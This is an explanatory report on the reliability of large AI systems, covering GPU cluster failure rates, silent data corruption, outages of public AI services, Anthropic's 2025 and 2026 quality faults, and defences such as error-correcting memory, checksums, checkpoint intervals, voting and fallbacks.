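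This calculation assumes that each fault affects only one output, but a flipped weight can affect many. If nobody reloads the model for 12 hours after the fault, and the device answers 1,000 questions an hour, a fault that changes 5% of answers will corrupt 600 of the 12,000 answers given in that time. The 10,000 devices have one fault every 1,000 hours between them, so they would produce an average of 0.6 corrupted answers per hour, 12,000 times the first estimate. The corrupted answers would come in rare bursts, each from a single device.

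For defective chips, the operator instead needs to know how many chips are defective and how often each one miscalculates under the actual workload. The error rate is hard to measure. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* describes a server that rarely made errors when every block of calculation was checked, but whose gradients were wrong at every step when checks were less frequent. The frequent checks had left the chips partly idle, and the defect caused fewer errors under the lighter load.

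## How often do the computers and software behind large models fail?

Operating records show how often faults occur on their own, which fault-injection experiments can't do because the experimenters cause the faults. The most detailed records come from training runs, in which thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common accelerators, work on one model for weeks.

Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training. Operators had planned 47 of these. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours, and about 78% of them had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Software handled almost all the recoveries, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work from staff.

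One broken GPU can stop the training of a large model because the GPUs exchange results after every step, and none can begin the next step until all of them have finished.

### Failure rates in different clusters

Dividing the number of unexpected interruptions by server-days allows a comparison between Llama 3's training run and others. At eight GPUs per server, Meta used 2,048 servers for 54 days, or about 110,600 server-days, so it had 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 server-days.

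The table gives the same rate for other clusters, also assuming eight GPUs per server where a source counts only GPUs. The figures for BLOOM, OPT-175B and Acme come from a survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). RSC-1 and RSC-2 are research clusters at Meta. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months and over 150 million GPU-hours of their use. The row for Meta's newer training job comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The last row comes from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which describes a cluster that trained a Korean language model. A100, H100 and B200 are successive generations of NVIDIA chips.

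| Run or cluster | GPUs | Record | Events per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 3–6 |
| OPT-175B | 992 A100 | Over 40 interruptions in two weeks | Over 23 |
| Acme | Over 1,000 A100 | A failure every 1–2 days | About 4–8 |
| RSC-1 | About 16,000 A100 | Hardware failures over 11 months | 6.50 |
| RSC-2 | About 8,000 A100 | Hardware failures over 11 months | 2.34 |
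| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100 | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 3.8 |
| Meta's newer job | About 32,000 | 678 interruptions | 2.3 |
| Lablup | 504 B200 | 17 failures in 55 days | 4.9 |

These rates don't show which generation of chips is the most reliable, because the sources count different events. Kokolis and colleagues count only failures they could attribute to the cluster, while the Llama 3 figure includes software bugs. Hardware caused about 78% of the interruptions in both Llama 3 and Meta's newer job, so the rates for hardware alone are about 3.0 for Llama 3 and 1.8 for the newer job. Lablup's rate is based on only 17 events, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8.

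RSC-1 and RSC-2 have the same design and chips, yet their failure rates differ almost threefold. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads on RSC-1 may explain this. The rate on RSC-1 also ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and faulty network links on a few servers caused a spike in the summer of 2024. Between those periods, the operators added a check for unreachable file systems, and the measured rate rose because the check detected failures that had probably been happening all along.

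### Why larger jobs stop more often

Suppose that each server fails independently at a constant rate λ. One server then runs for a time t without failing with probability exp(−λt). A job that needs n servers at once continues only if all of them survive, so the probabilities multiply:

R(t) = exp(−λt) × exp(−λt) × … = exp(−nλt).

The job therefore fails at a rate of nλ, and its mean time to failure is 1/(nλ). Doubling the number of servers halves this time. The table applies this formula to the failure rates of Meta's newer job and RSC-1.

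| Job size | Servers | Mean time to failure at 2.3 per 1,000 server-days | At 6.5 per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs | 1 | 435 days | 154 days |
| 1,024 GPUs | 128 | 3.4 days | 1.2 days |
| 16,384 GPUs | 2,048 | 5.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 100,000 GPUs | 12,500 | 50 minutes | 18 minutes |

Kokolis and colleagues report that jobs on 4 to 512 RSC-1 servers closely followed this formula. But they give a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, where their own failure rate implies 29 hours.

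The formula still works if some servers are worse than others, since the job's failure rate is then the sum of the individual rates. In that case, removing a few bad servers helps a lot. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, although some of these exclusions were precautions. The formula works less well when servers fail from a shared cause. For example, a storage failure that stops every server at once may interrupt a small job as often as a large one.

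Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. If recovery takes 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes go into training, or 44%. Scaled up to 100,000 GPUs, the failure rate of their smaller job would give a failure every 50 minutes and leave 80% of the time for training. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs extends over several buildings, so it may well fail more often per server, but the case for abandoning lockstep training is much stronger at 18 minutes than at 50. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that 100,000 network links alone would produce the first failure in under half an hour if each link lasted five years on average.

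### Which parts fail

GPU problems caused 58.7% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 17.2% of all unexpected interruptions, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). In Meta's newer job, this memory was the largest cause, at 22.9%, followed by devices on the connections inside each server, at 18.0%. Faulty calculation by GPUs, previously the top cause, had fallen to 7.4%. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to repairs of specific faults and quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. At Lablup, the largest named cause was errors on NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server, which accounted for 5 of the 17 failures.

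Delta, a US supercomputer, has both A100s and H100s, which allows a fairer comparison of the two generations. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) covered 9.6 million hours of use on the A100s and 2.1 million on the H100s. Memory errors that the error-correcting code couldn't repair occurred once every 283,271 hours on an A100 and once every 88,768 hours on an H100. The H100's rate was therefore 3.2 times as high, mostly because each H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory and each A100 has 40. Per gigabyte, the H100's error rate was about a third higher.

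The H100s did much better on other types of error. A helper processor that takes over work from the GPU's driver produced 3,857 errors on the A100s and only 3 on the H100s. The A100s also had 1,922 NVLink errors, while the H100s had none. The difference in exposure is far too small to explain these gaps. However, the H100 data cover only 146 days, compared with 895 for the A100s, so they cannot show how the newer chips wear. The H100s also came in modules that combine a GPU with an ordinary processor, and Cui and colleagues think this tighter packaging contributed to the improvement.

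Despite these differences, the two kinds of server had nearly the same availability, 99.4% for the A100s and 99.3% for the H100s. Servers were down for an average of nine or ten minutes a day, but one A100 server was out of service for 23 hours after a single error in the helper processor.

### How common are defective processors?

Processor errors that occur without any alert, known as silent data corruption, are harder to count. According to Tyagi and colleagues, Meta attributed six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training to such errors, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

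In Meta's newer job, silent corruption or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions, all of which engineers traced to seven servers, or about one in 600. At the job's overall failure rate, 678 interruptions correspond to about 74 days, so a new defective server turned up every ten or eleven days on average, close to Google's estimate. The 37 interruptions were more frequent, about one every two days, because the same servers failed repeatedly.

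Finding the faulty server took between several hours and several days each time. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion in the model, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Meta's engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and confirmed the defect with diagnostic tools. They also built a test that repeats the same training steps on one server and checks whether the results are identical. The count of seven is a minimum because it excludes any server whose errors never produced an invalid number or a visibly worse model.

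### Effective training time and goodput

Operators often summarise a training run by its effective training time ratio (ETTR), which *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) defines as productive training time divided by the job's elapsed time. Kokolis and colleagues count time spent queueing as part of elapsed time. They exclude from productive time any time spent restarting, saving checkpoints (copies of the training state), or repeating work done since the last checkpoint.

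Llama 3 had an effective training time ratio (ETTR) above 90%. Meta's newer job reached 95% to 97%, even though it stopped more often, about every 2.6 hours, because it used twice as many GPUs. Its ETTR was higher because each interruption took up at most five to eight minutes, compared with at most about 17 minutes for Llama 3. A high ETTR can therefore result from fast recovery as much as from rare failures.

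ETTR also doesn't measure speed. Suppose a job runs for 100 hours and loses 10 to restarts and repeated work, so its ETTR is 90%. If a slow server makes every training step take 25% longer, the ETTR is still 90%, but the job completes only 72 hours' worth of normal training. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow components, which delayed completion by about 35% on average. Training on corrupted numbers also counts as productive until someone notices and discards the result.

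Figures published together may not describe the same thing. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance had an ETTR of 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs and detected about 44,000 failures in that period. The lost 3% is about 65 hours, so if all the failures had hit one job, recovery would have taken an average of only five seconds per failure. The failure count must therefore cover much more than that job.

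Goodput is the amount of productive work that all the jobs in a cluster complete per unit of time. It captures side effects that the ETTR of one job misses. In Meta's research clusters, one job on 1,024 GPUs restarted 35 times, displacing other jobs 548 times. Such displacement accounted for 16% of the goodput that RSC-1 lost to hardware failures. But goodput, as Kokolis and colleagues use it, leaves out waiting time, and a cluster can have high goodput while one project in it makes no progress.

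Averages over jobs can also be misleading. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of the jobs on RSC-1, but those jobs used 18.7% of the running time, because large jobs are rare and fail most often.

### Outages of public services

Once a model is in service, users experience failures as outages. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the outage records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI published up to August 2024. They followed OpenAI's practice of counting a minute of partial outage, which affects a minority of users, as 0.3 minutes of downtime. The last column of the table uses the same records but counts partial outages in full.

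| Service | Median time to resolve an incident | Median time between incidents | Availability | Availability with partial outages in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.32 hours | 2.0 days | 99.66% | 99.36% |
| OpenAI API | 1.23 hours | 2.0 days | 99.82% | 99.58% |
| Claude | 0.93 hours | 1.7 days | 99.84% | 99.50% |
| Anthropic API | 0.77 hours | 2.1 days | 99.92% | 99.72% |
| Character.AI | 1.00 hours | 3.9 days | 99.59% | 99.27% |

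The weight given to partial outages matters most for Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. All of its outages were partial, and counting them in full more than triples its downtime. Neither column shows what a particular customer experienced. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025) states that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error.

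Mean times to resolve were between two and four hours, longer than the medians, because 6% to 8% of incidents lasted more than a day. The recorded times also start late. During a large ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, user complaints began to rise around 17:30, but OpenAI's record starts at 17:56, when its staff began to investigate. They found the cause at 20:39 and put a fix in place ten minutes later.

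Anthropic's API had an outage on 83% of the days when Claude did. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different companies and suggest using one company's service as a backup for another's. Their figures leave some doubt about this, since ChatGPT had outages on 24% of the days when Claude did, but on only 11% of all days. The difference may be chance, because ChatGPT and Claude had outages on the same day only seven times.

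Outages have remained common since then. Notebookcheck (2026) lists errors across OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on 3 September 2026, a few days after several Claude models had failed at the same time. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis of complaints that US users sent to the website Downdetector. Across four AI apps, days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Complaints measure downtime poorly, because a service that is gaining users quickly will pass such a threshold more often even if it is no less reliable.

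### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

At one large cloud provider, people had to detect 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services because automatic monitors missed them, compared with 13.7% in other services, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025). The AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve than those in other services.

Three faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The service kept running throughout, and Anthropic learned of the problem from users.

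The routing fault began on 5 August. It sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while most got none. Among requests made through Amazon's cloud service, the affected share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it was almost zero.

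The token-corruption fault followed on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on Google's TPU chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters and syntax errors in code. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice that put the degradation of Opus 4.1 at 56.5 hours.

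The compiler fault was in the step that picks the next token. Claude's token probabilities are spread over several chips, which must all identify the same token as the most probable. The compiler had converted some calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, so the chips' results sometimes differed and the most probable token was dropped. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025, it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes, this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the fault in its Haiku 3.5 model, suspected it in two others, and switched to an exact method.

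Anthropic had run benchmarks, made spot checks and released changes to small groups of users first. It gives several reasons why these measures missed the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its scores barely changed. The evaluations were noisy, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to any one change.

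A benchmark is a weak way to detect this fault. In early August, the routing fault would have affected about eight questions in a 1,000-question test sent through the affected service. Even if all eight answers were wrong, the score would have dropped by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is within the test's margin of error of about 2.5 points for a model that gets 80% right. Yet if every misrouted request counted as a failure, the 24 days with 0.8% of requests misrouted would equal a complete 4.6-hour outage of Sonnet 4.

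Anthropic closed its status-page incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began. The company said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and that it had developed tests that better distinguish working setups from broken ones.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

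- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it respond faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning disappeared again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
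- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. This lowered the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

Only the 26 March bug was a fault in the usual sense of a program not doing what its designers intended. The other two changes worked as designed but made the product worse for users, so whether they count as failures depends on whose requirements define correct service.

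The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff, who took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to keep answers short had passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, so a customer who tested the models through it would have found nothing wrong.

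## How can an AI system keep working after a component fails?

A training run can continue despite a server failure every few hours, and a public service can stay available when one of its suppliers has an outage. Engineers can correct an error before it spreads, return to a saved state, run several units in parallel, or switch to a simpler substitute. These methods require memory, computing time or spare equipment, and none covers every fault. The EU's AI Act permits redundancy but does not require it, so developers can choose whether to use it.

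### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits, called check bits, with each block of data. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The groups overlap, so when one bit flips, the combination of groups that no longer match their check bits shows which bit it was, and the memory controller flips it back. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which takes 12.5% more storage.

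Error-correcting codes in GPU memory can correct one flipped bit per block and detect two, but they can't repair two (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026, *Leto*). After a double flip, the driver blocks access to the damaged region, and the program using it may crash. At the rate Cui and colleagues measured on H100s, a job on 16,384 GPUs would have an uncorrectable error about every 5.4 hours.

The codes protect only stored data. If an arithmetic unit miscalculates, the memory stores the wrong result together with check bits that match it.

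### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Neural networks do most of their arithmetic as matrix multiplications, and a checksum can test a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a chip multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a fault changes the 50 to 58.

To get the expected row sums of the product, the program adds up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by these sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. For the columns, it adds up each column of A, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies these sums by B: 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

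| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | **58** | **101** | **93** |
| Actual sum | 62 | **80** | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | **72** | | |

Only the sums for row 2 and column 2 don't match, and both are off by 8, so the entry where they cross is 8 too large. Subtracting 8 restores the 50. The check adds little arithmetic for large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and checking the rows adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic, although the chip also needs time to read the matrices again.

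The sums match exactly for whole numbers, but floating-point arithmetic rounds, so the two sums differ slightly even when the chip has no fault. The program therefore has to allow differences up to a threshold. The classical formula for the threshold works for 32-bit numbers but not for bfloat16 at this matrix size. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free multiplications on one GPU and set a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the results. The check detected 304 of 400 flips in exponent bits (76%), below the 90% target he had set in advance. It detected none of the 600 cases with flips in the lowest fraction bits.

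Those missed flips changed a value by at most about 3%, which a model will often tolerate. Results on real defects are more worrying. The study of 15 defective servers also tested checksums, using 32-bit numbers, and Khosla reports that they missed the corruption on 14 of the 15 because the errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding error.

Checksums are also hard to install because, according to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, most multiplications in training run inside chip makers' closed libraries, which operators can't modify. The paper proposes repairing the result after the multiplication. Its method sorts the entries into groups and gives each group its own checksum, so that several errors can be located separately. *Not All Errors Are Equal* checks only the most sensitive layers, which recovered most of the accuracy lost to injected faults with a fraction of the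 arithmetic that full protection requires.

### Limits on activation values

A simpler defence is to limit the range of the numbers that pass between layers. Engineers run the model without faults on typical inputs and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer. When the model is in use, the program replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit or with zero. For example, if a layer's activations normally lie between −20 and 60, replacing a corrupted value of 10³⁸ with the nearest limit gives 60, which is much less likely to corrupt the model's output. The check takes one or two comparisons per value.

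Limits on activation values work against flips in the highest exponent bit, which did the most damage in injection experiments. They would do less against defective circuits, which mostly produced zeros or other valid numbers in simulations by Tung and colleagues. A limit can't detect a zero or any other wrong value within the normal range. Limits that are too tight also cause errors by clipping the large activations that unusual but legitimate inputs produce.

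### How often to save a checkpoint

When a training job crashes, it can restart from its last checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, and rare ones waste time on repeating lost work. Let C be the time that saving takes, M the mean time between failures, and T the working time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure can come at any point in the interval, so it destroys T/2 of work on average, and with one failure every M this costs a share T/(2M). Together,

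lost share = C/T + T/(2M).

The derivative with respect to T is −C/T² + 1/(2M). It is zero when

T = √(2CM).

Young published this result in 1974 in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* and applied it to an IBM mainframe that took 15 seconds to save and ran for almost 15 hours between failures. The calculated interval between saves was 21 minutes. Engineers now call the optimum interval the Young–Daly interval because Daly refined the result in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006).

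If a checkpoint takes one minute to save and failures are three hours apart on average, the checkpoint interval that minimizes lost time is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes, and the job loses about 10.5% of its time.

| Minutes between checkpoints | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0% | 1.4% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 2.8% | 12.8% |
| 19 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
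| 40 | 2.5% | 11.1% | 13.6% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

The total time lost changes little near the best interval between saves, so an operator needs only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Saving faster helps much more than fine-tuning the interval. If the job pauses for only one second while the rest of the saving happens in the background, the best interval falls to about two and a half minutes and the loss to 1.4%. Restarts add to the loss whatever the interval, and a ten-minute restart every three hours takes another 5.6% of the time.

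Young's formula for how long to wait between saves assumes that saving takes much less time than the machine runs between failures. Daly simulated a machine that failed every 15 minutes on average and needed 5 minutes to save. For this machine, Young's formula gives 12.2 minutes between saves, while Daly's refined version gives 9.1 minutes, which agreed closely with the simulation.

It also assumes that someone notices the failure at once. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) show in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* that when detection takes longer than the interval, the best interval becomes slightly longer than the detection delay. They recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, because the newest may already contain the error. This is essential when corruption is silent, because every recent checkpoint could be damaged by the time engineers trace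 it, which sometimes took days at Meta.

### Recovery without a full restart

For the largest clusters, ordinary checkpoints are too infrequent. Meta's jobs commonly save every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues report that 100,000 GPUs have a failure every 18 minutes on average. At that rate, a job would have only about a 16% chance of reaching its next checkpoint. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that saving more often is difficult because checkpoints are very large, GPUs share a storage network that is often slower than the training network, and copying data out of GPU memory disrupts the computation.

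After every training step, *PHOENIX* copies the part of the training state that exists on only one server into a neighbouring server's memory, which avoids the storage network. When a server fails, a spare takes its place and loads that copy, and the job repeats at most one step. In tests on up to 512 GPUs, recovery took about 40 seconds, and the copying caused no measurable delay because it ran alongside the training. But the operator has to keep spare servers ready, and would still need an ordinary checkpoint if a server and the neighbour holding its copy failed together.

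Leto recovers training after failures that stop a program but leave the GPU usable. It keeps the training state in memory that survives the crash, with a second program ready to take over. It also stores parity data in the server's main memory, which it can use to rebuild damaged regions of GPU memory. On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, with a failure injected every ten minutes, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint systems.

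This helps more when a larger share of failures leave the hardware usable. Kim and colleagues cite shares of 22.7% in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. If all failures otherwise took equally long to fix, recovering from these failures five times faster would cut total recovery time by 18% in the first case and 58% in the second.

At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops, and the other 11 continue training. Once repaired, the group copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress, after which all 12 have identical weights again. In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, repeatedly removing and returning groups had no lasting effect on the model's quality.

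Meta calculates that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80% by cutting the complete standstill after each failure from ten minutes to three. The three-minute figure seems optimistic. In the one full-scale test, the cluster stood still for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when the group returned, which would put effective training time at about 72%. Meta expects two later fixes to halve the first standstill, bringing the total to about three minutes, but it had not yet tested them at full scale.

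### Voting and common-cause failure

A chatbot or a brake controller can't always go back and try again, so designers may run several units at once. In three-way voting, three units do the same work and a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. If each is right with probability 0.95 and they fail independently, the vote is right with probability

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993.

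The failure probability falls from 5% to about 0.7%, for three times the computing cost.

Independence is a strong assumption. The units may share a power supply, a prompt or a faulty document, and one such fault can defeat all of them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that a fifth of each unit's failures are shared. All three then fail together with probability 0.01. The rest of the time, each fails independently with probability 0.04/0.99, or about 0.0404, and at least two fail with probability 0.0048. The total is

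0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0048 = 0.0147,

or about 1.5%, twice the earlier figure. Adding more units can't bring it below 1%.

If failures aren't independent, a majority vote of three units can be less reliable than a single unit. For example, if units always failed in pairs, and each of the three possible pairs failed 2.5% of the time, each unit would fail 5% of the time but the vote would fail 7.5% of the time.

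Voting can fail too. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read hazard codes from chemical safety pages and combined their answers by vote, testing nine substances ten times each. Over the 90 runs, the best model made no mistakes, the middle one failed 7 times, the weakest failed 30 times, and the vote failed once. In that run, a server error had removed one model's answer, so the remaining two had to agree, and one of them had missed a code.

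Voting therefore protected the system against its weaker members but did no better than using the best model alone. Nine substances are too few to say which would be more reliable in general. A designer who doesn't know in advance which model is best may still prefer the vote. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the voter failed on 5% of requests, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

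### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI models may share more than the assumed fifth of their failures. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same Mistral model, they failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. That was 90% of the tasks on which at least one agent failed.

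Some of this overlap could come from the second agent inheriting the first one's mistakes, but two copies also failed together in about 83% of the cases where either failed when the agents never saw each other's work. Using a different model for one agent reduced the overlap without removing it. In the handoff tasks, the overlap was 74% with another model from the same company and 79% with one from a different company. The same-company figure is lower partly because that model was weaker and often failed alone. After allowing for that weakness, changing the company made no consistent difference.

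*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer, not how often they fail on the same task. It also found more shared errors among more accurate models, so replacing weak models with strong ones may make their votes less independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

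Averaging forecasts from several models also helps less when their errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. For three equally accurate forecasters, averaging reduces the typical error by only about 8% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 32% when it is 0.2.

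All of these figures come from tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence of such failures in deployed multi-agent systems is still limited.

Engineers can calculate a guaranteed minimum reliability without assuming that components fail independently, but it may be too low to use. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time and all four must succeed, their failures could be spread so that at least one always fails, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise this minimum by measuring how often agents succeed together, then using a program to find the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements. In a test where all four agents succeeded on 53% of 717 tasks, the guaranteed minimum was 25% using data on pairs of agents and 41% using data on groups of three.

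Shared failures do less harm in a chain where every agent must succeed, because they concentrate the failures on fewer tasks. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that use the same model. For a chain of two such agents, the product underestimates reliability. It is more dangerous to multiply the failure probabilities of a main system and its backup and conclude that both will almost never fail at once.

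### Fallbacks and their shared dependencies

A fallback takes over when the main system can't do its job, usually with a reduced service. It can only help if something detects the failure. Suppose the main system fails on 1% of requests, a monitor detects 80% of these failures, and the fallback handles 95% of the requests it receives. The remaining failure rate is

0.01 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.0024,

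or 0.24%. If the failures are fluent wrong answers and the monitor detects only 20% of them, the rate is 0.81%, hardly better than having no fallback. A better fallback would barely change this figure, so the money would be better spent on the monitor.

The options differ in how much service they preserve and in how they fail:

- **A backup model** can do nearly everything the main model does. But prompts and output formats that work with one model may not work with another, and the backup needs enough capacity for all the traffic at once.
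- **A rule-based substitute** does less but has few causes of failure in common with a neural network. A refund service could approve claims that exactly match its policy and leave the others until the model is back.
- **A human queue** can handle unusual cases, but only slowly. If ten clerks take five minutes per question, they answer 120 an hour. The insurer in the earlier example receives 1,000 an hour, so a three-hour outage would leave a backlog of 2,640 questions.
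- **A safe stop** gives up the service to prevent harm. It suits a metal press. A car in the fast lane has to reach a safe place first, and an agent that has paid for a flight but not yet received the ticket has to leave a record that someone can act on.

Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending a question to a human reviewer whenever the models disagree. They would include the reviewer in the calculation as another component with its own failure probability. This wouldn't catch mistakes that all the models share, because the models would agree.

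An idle backup can break without anyone noticing. If a backup breaks on average once every 500 days and only a test reveals it, it will be broken about 29% of the time with yearly tests and about 3% with monthly tests. The test has to switch the main system off, or feed it faults, under realistic traffic. Testers should try crashes, slow replies and wrong answers separately, because a monitor may detect only some of them. They should also measure how long the switch takes and check that the main system can take the work back.

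Causing failures deliberately often reveals problems nobody predicted. When Meta's engineers shut down a group of GPUs in their full-scale test, a device that smooths the cluster's power consumption and a software bug each added 45 seconds to the standstill. The engineers had also injected about 1,500 failures into smaller jobs to test the tool that finds the faulty server, and it identified the correct one in 97.8% of cases.

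A backup is least useful when it and the main system depend on the same failed component. Suppose a service and its backup are each down 0.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If both use the same login server, and that server causes 0.1 percentage points of each one's downtime, both are down at once for almost nine hours a year. Anthropic's API, for example, would have been a poor backup for the Claude app because the two usually had outages on the same days.

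Shared data can be harder to spot than shared servers. If the insurer's main and backup models come from different companies but read the same outdated policy documents, both will quote the wrong excess, and a monitor that compares their answers will detect no disagreement. To find these dependencies, engineers can list everything both systems use, including documents, passwords, network links and staff, then test whether the fallback still works when each one is unavailable or wrong.

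## How consistently do AI agents perform when runs are repeated and tools fail?

Even when every server, document and tool works, an AI agent may complete a task on one run and fail at it on the next. Developers usually publish an agent's average success rate, which doesn't show this variation.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. The steady agent solves the same eight tasks every time and never solves the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on any run. Both succeed 80% of the time on average, but they differ on other measures.

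| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 0.8⁵ = 33% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The erratic agent is the better choice for a programmer whose tests reject faulty code, because the programmer can let it try five times and keep a version that works. An airline issuing refunds needs the steady agent, because it can't make five attempts and keep only the correct one.

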